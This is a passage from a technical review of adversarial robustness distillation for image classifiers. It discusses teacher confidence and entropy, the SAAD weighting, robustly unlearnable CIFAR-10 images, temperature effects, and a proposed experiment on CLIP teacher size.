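Across the 15 teachers, the share of transferable training images has a correlation of 0.94 with the student's average robust accuracy. Lee and Chung studied four of the teachers more closely, using RSLAD:

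| Teacher | Teacher's AutoAttack accuracy | Student's AutoAttack accuracy | Transferable share | Late drop under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, trained with LTD | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.981 | 0.15 points |
| WideResNet-70-16, from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.677 | 0.20 points |
| WideResNet-94-16, from Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 44.07% | 0.199 | 5.44 points |
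| WideResNet-28-10, from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* | 63.38% | 41.08% | 0.149 | 7.01 points |

The late drop is the fall in accuracy from the student's best checkpoint to its last, a sign of overfitting. The two teachers with small transferable shares also labeled the student's attacked images very confidently. When Lee and Chung trained students on different halves of the data, these teachers' students disagreed much more with each other under attack.

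The correlation doesn't prove that transfer causes success, because the student generates the attacks, and a student that trains badly might also produce attacks that transfer less. A better causal test kept the teacher fixed and gradually mixed true labels into its outputs. As the labels became more confident, disagreement between students and overfitting both grew steadily. This suggests confidence is at least part of the cause.

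Their method, Sample-wise Adaptive Adversarial Distillation (SAAD), multiplies each image's loss by the entropy of the teacher's output on the attacked image:

$$w(x)=-\sum_c q_c(x_S)\ln q_c(x_S).$$

Entropy is zero when the teacher puts all its probability on one class and largest when it gives every class equal probability. SAAD therefore nearly ignores images on which the teacher stays certain. It decides which images are transferable without attacking the teacher, which saves time when the teacher is large.

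The ResNet-18 reached 50.34% accuracy under AutoAttack when trained with SAAD and the teacher from Bartoldson and colleagues, compared with 44.94% with the best earlier distillation method and 46.46% with TRADES. SAAD also raised the transferable share from 0.199 to 0.326. On CIFAR-100, the gain over the best earlier distillation method was 2.8 points. With an LTD teacher, which already had a high transferable share, the gain was only 0.1 points. SAAD also averages the student's weights during training, which can reduce overfitting by itself, so the weighting may not explain all of the improvement.

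The paper's theoretical link between entropy and transfer doesn't support the weighting. Lee and Chung prove that the difference between the two sides of the transfer condition is at least H + ln m, where H is the teacher's entropy on x_S and m is the smallest probability in its output on x_T. With C classes, H is at most ln C and m is at most 1/C, so this lower bound is never above zero. They say the bound can be uninformative for overconfident teachers, but it can't establish a positive difference for any teacher. They present the weighting as a heuristic, and the evidence for it is experimental.

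### Images that the student cannot learn robustly

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, propose a mechanism by which confident labels do harm. They trained 60 networks of each student architecture, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and kept each network's most robust checkpoint. They then attacked every CIFAR-10 training image with PGD-10. An image is robustly unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 networks misclassify it under this attack.

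| Student | Robustly unlearnable images | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 | 18.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 10.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 3.4% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 3.1% |

Larger networks learn many of these "unlearnable" images, so most of them can't simply be defective. With enough training, even a ResNet-18 classifies nearly all of them correctly under attack, but it seems to do so by memorising them. When Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images, the network fitted the wrong labels too, and its robust accuracy on test images barely changed. Shuffling the labels of equally many learnable images severely reduced that accuracy.

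Their theory explains how memorising a few images can ruin robustness on others. It uses a small two-layer network and images made of patches. One patch contains a feature that identifies the class, and the rest contain random noise. Most images have a feature that the student can detect, but a few have one that it can't.

1. The student learns the detectable feature early, and images that contain it soon stop affecting the weights much.
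2. The remaining pressure comes from images with the undetectable feature. If the teacher labels them confidently, the student has to raise its score for the right class.
3. Only the noise patches are left to raise that score, so the student memorises their noise.
4. An attacker can then add the memorised noise to a new image and override the feature that the student did learn.

The teacher's confidence affects the gradient of the student's loss. With two classes, let s and t be the student's and teacher's scores for the correct class, and let σ turn a score into a probability. The derivative of the loss with respect to s is σ(s) − σ(t). Suppose the student is undecided, with s = 0. If the teacher is also undecided (t = 0), the derivative is zero and the student has nothing to memorise. If t = 10, the derivative is about −0.5, almost the same as with a hard label.

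Lee and Chung prove that, with high probability, the student's robust test error approaches zero with the undecided teacher and is at least about one half with the confident one. Both teachers are robust, but the confident one can also use a feature that the student can't.

The model makes this failure easier to prove because training attacks can change only the patch with the class feature, while test attacks can change the whole image. Real adversarial training also attacks the noise, which might discourage a student from relying on it. Lee and Chung regard the restriction as an idealised setting that makes the failure more significant, but it also means that the student is never trained against attacks on the noise it memorises.

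Their experiments on real images agree with the theory. When they replaced up to 20% of a set of learnable CIFAR-10 images with unlearnable ones, the ResNet-18's robust test accuracy fell if it was trained on hard labels or by a confident teacher, but stayed stable if it was trained by an uncertain teacher.

### Choosing a teacher by its entropy

To choose a teacher in advance, Lee and Chung measure the average entropy of its predictions on unlearnable images. To save time, they treat the images that a single adversarially trained network misclassifies at its best checkpoint as unlearnable. They perturb these images with a PGD-10 attack on that network, then run the teacher on the results. Across 19 public teachers, higher entropy correlated with more robust students, while higher robust accuracy in the teacher correlated with less robust ones.

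They also compared two teachers, the WideResNet-70-16 from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* and a WideResNet-34-20 trained with LTD, across five distillation methods.

| | Low-entropy teacher | High-entropy teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy on unlearnable images | 0.059 | 1.882 |
| Teacher's AutoAttack accuracy | 66.10% | 57.71% |
| Students' average clean accuracy | 84.33% | 85.10% |
| Students' average AutoAttack accuracy | 40.68% | 50.59% |
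| Students' average late drop | 7.23 points | 0.53 points |

With ten classes, an entropy of 0.059 means that one class gets about 99.3% of the probability and the rest is divided evenly. An entropy of 1.882 is close to that of an even split over six or seven classes. Students trained with the less robust teacher were almost ten points more robust than those trained with the other teacher.

The high-entropy teacher itself learned from a non-robust teacher, because it was trained with LTD, which uses the softened labels of a standard classifier. Those softened labels probably explain much of its uncertainty. The two best teachers in the 2025 comparison were also LTD networks.

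### What applies to a non-robust teacher

The gradient argument applies in full when the teacher labels only clean images. A robust and a non-robust teacher that give identical outputs on those images would train identical students, given the same random choices. The theorem therefore also applies to a non-robust teacher if its labels on clean images have the assumed confidence.

It is less certain whether real non-robust teachers fail this way. A standard classifier usually fits its training set almost perfectly, so it is probably confident even on images that a small student can't learn robustly. By this account, it should be a bad teacher at a temperature of 1, as *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* found.

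But late memorisation doesn't explain why the standard teacher's student already had poor robustness at its best checkpoint. That student lost only 0.8 points under AutoAttack between its best and last checkpoints, whereas students of confident robust teachers lost about seven points under PGD. Something else about the labels must have contributed, perhaps the standard teacher's ranking of the wrong classes.

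The entropy measure needs changing before it can help choose a non-robust teacher. It uses attacked images, on which a non-robust teacher may be confidently wrong, or uncertain only because the attack has partly succeeded. For a method that runs the teacher on clean images, entropy on those images would be more relevant, but the correlation found across 19 robust teachers might not hold for it.

Of the three, robust saturation is the least certain to apply to CLIP teachers. CLIP models differ in pretraining data as well as size, and a larger one is not necessarily more confident on the images that matter. Unlike a standard classifier, CLIP also hasn't been fitted to the student's training labels, so it could be less certain about the difficult images. That would make it a better teacher by the 2026 argument, but this is conjecture.

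### Does a good attack transfer or not?

SAAD favours images on which attacks transfer from the student to the teacher, while proxy labelling, as in HPT-GPD, depends on attacks that don't transfer. These are compatible because "transfer" means something different in each. In proxy labelling, an attack transfers if it makes the teacher predict the wrong class, whereas in SAAD it only has to shift the teacher's output towards the teacher's own worst case.

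Suppose a robust teacher gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.70 on a clean image and 0.55 under an attack on the teacher itself. An attack on the student lowers the teacher's probability from 0.70 to 0.60. The resulting output has a divergence of 0.023 from the clean output and 0.005 from the output under the teacher's own attack, so the attack on the student counts as transferable. The teacher is still right and its label is softer than on the clean image, so the image would suit both methods.

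A non-robust teacher might give the correct class a probability of 0.99 on the clean image and 0.01 under its own attack. If the attack on the student lowers this probability to 0.60, the teacher's output has a divergence of 1.17 from its clean output and 2.09 from its output under its own attack, so the attack doesn't count as transferable. In this symmetrical example, the attack would count only if the probability fell to 0.50 or below, where the teacher's label is useless or wrong.

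The finding that transferable attacks are good for distillation shouldn't be applied to non-robust teachers as it stands. The entropy weight would also be risky for them. It would usefully give a low weight to confident wrong labels, but it would give an equally low weight to confident right ones and the highest weight to images on which the attack had nearly fooled the teacher. A fairer test of a proxy teacher would report both how often its top class is right on the student's current attacks and how much probability it assigns to the other classes.

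### What changes the matching gap

The matching gap is the divergence between the teacher's output on the clean image and the student's output under attack. Temperature, the student's starting weights and its capacity each affect it. In a made-up ten-class example that helps separate their effects, the teacher gives the right class a probability of 0.999 and divides the rest evenly among the other nine. The student can't learn the image robustly, so under attack it gives every class a probability of 0.1.

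| Teacher's label | Probability of right class | Entropy | Matching gap | Upward push on the correct logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 0.999 | 0.01 | 2.29 | 0.90 |
| τ = 5 | 0.407 | 1.98 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

The temperature here divides only the teacher's logits, as in LTD and CKTAT. Softening cuts the gap to about one seventh and the pressure to memorise the image to about one third. It also brings the label's entropy close to that of the good teacher in the 2026 comparison. This may partly explain why τ = 5 worked so much better than τ = 1 for Zhou and Pei.

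Temperature, however, softens every label, while the ideal teacher in the theory is uncertain only about images the student can't learn. On images the student can learn, softening leaves less room for error. The student's decision is safe if its output is within a total variation distance of 0.50 of the sharp label, but with the soft label it must be within 0.17. Setting the temperature for each image by how hard the student finds it would fit the theory better.

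Starting the student as a copy of the teacher doesn't reduce the gap under attack at first. If an attack makes the copy as confident in a wrong class as it was in the right one, the gap to the sharp label is about 9.1, compared with only 2.3 for a network with random weights that gives every class a probability of 0.1. The copy's advantage is that it can already recognise the classes. The starting weights don't change what the architecture can represent, which may be why they raised robust accuracy by only about one point in CKTAT.

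The student's capacity determines how small the gap can become. If the gap were zero on images the student can learn robustly and matched the table's values on the rest, the average gap over the training set with sharp labels would be 0.24 for a ResNet-18 and 0.07 for a WideResNet-34-10. With softened labels, it would be about 0.03 and 0.01. These figures are only illustrative, but they agree with the finding that standard teachers helped the WideResNet and hurt the ResNet-18, and that softening mattered a lot for the smaller network.

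### The comparison that would isolate teacher size

None of FARE, PMG-AFT, HPT-GPD and Robustness Tokens varies the size of a CLIP or DINOv2 teacher while keeping an adversarially trained student fixed. DAD comes closest, because it trained the same ResNet-34 with a small and a large CLIP teacher, but its students had no robust accuracy to compare.

A suitable experiment would train the same small network, from the same starting weights, with each of several CLIP models from one family as its teacher. The student would train on attacks against itself, with the teacher's predictions on clean images as targets. Using a fixed temperature would show the total effect of choosing a larger teacher. Repeating the experiment with each teacher's temperature adjusted so that all the labels had the same average entropy on images the student can't learn would remove most of the effect of confidence. If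 the larger teacher hurt only at the fixed temperature, its confidence would be the likely cause. If it hurt in both cases, the cause would probably be other information in its predictions.
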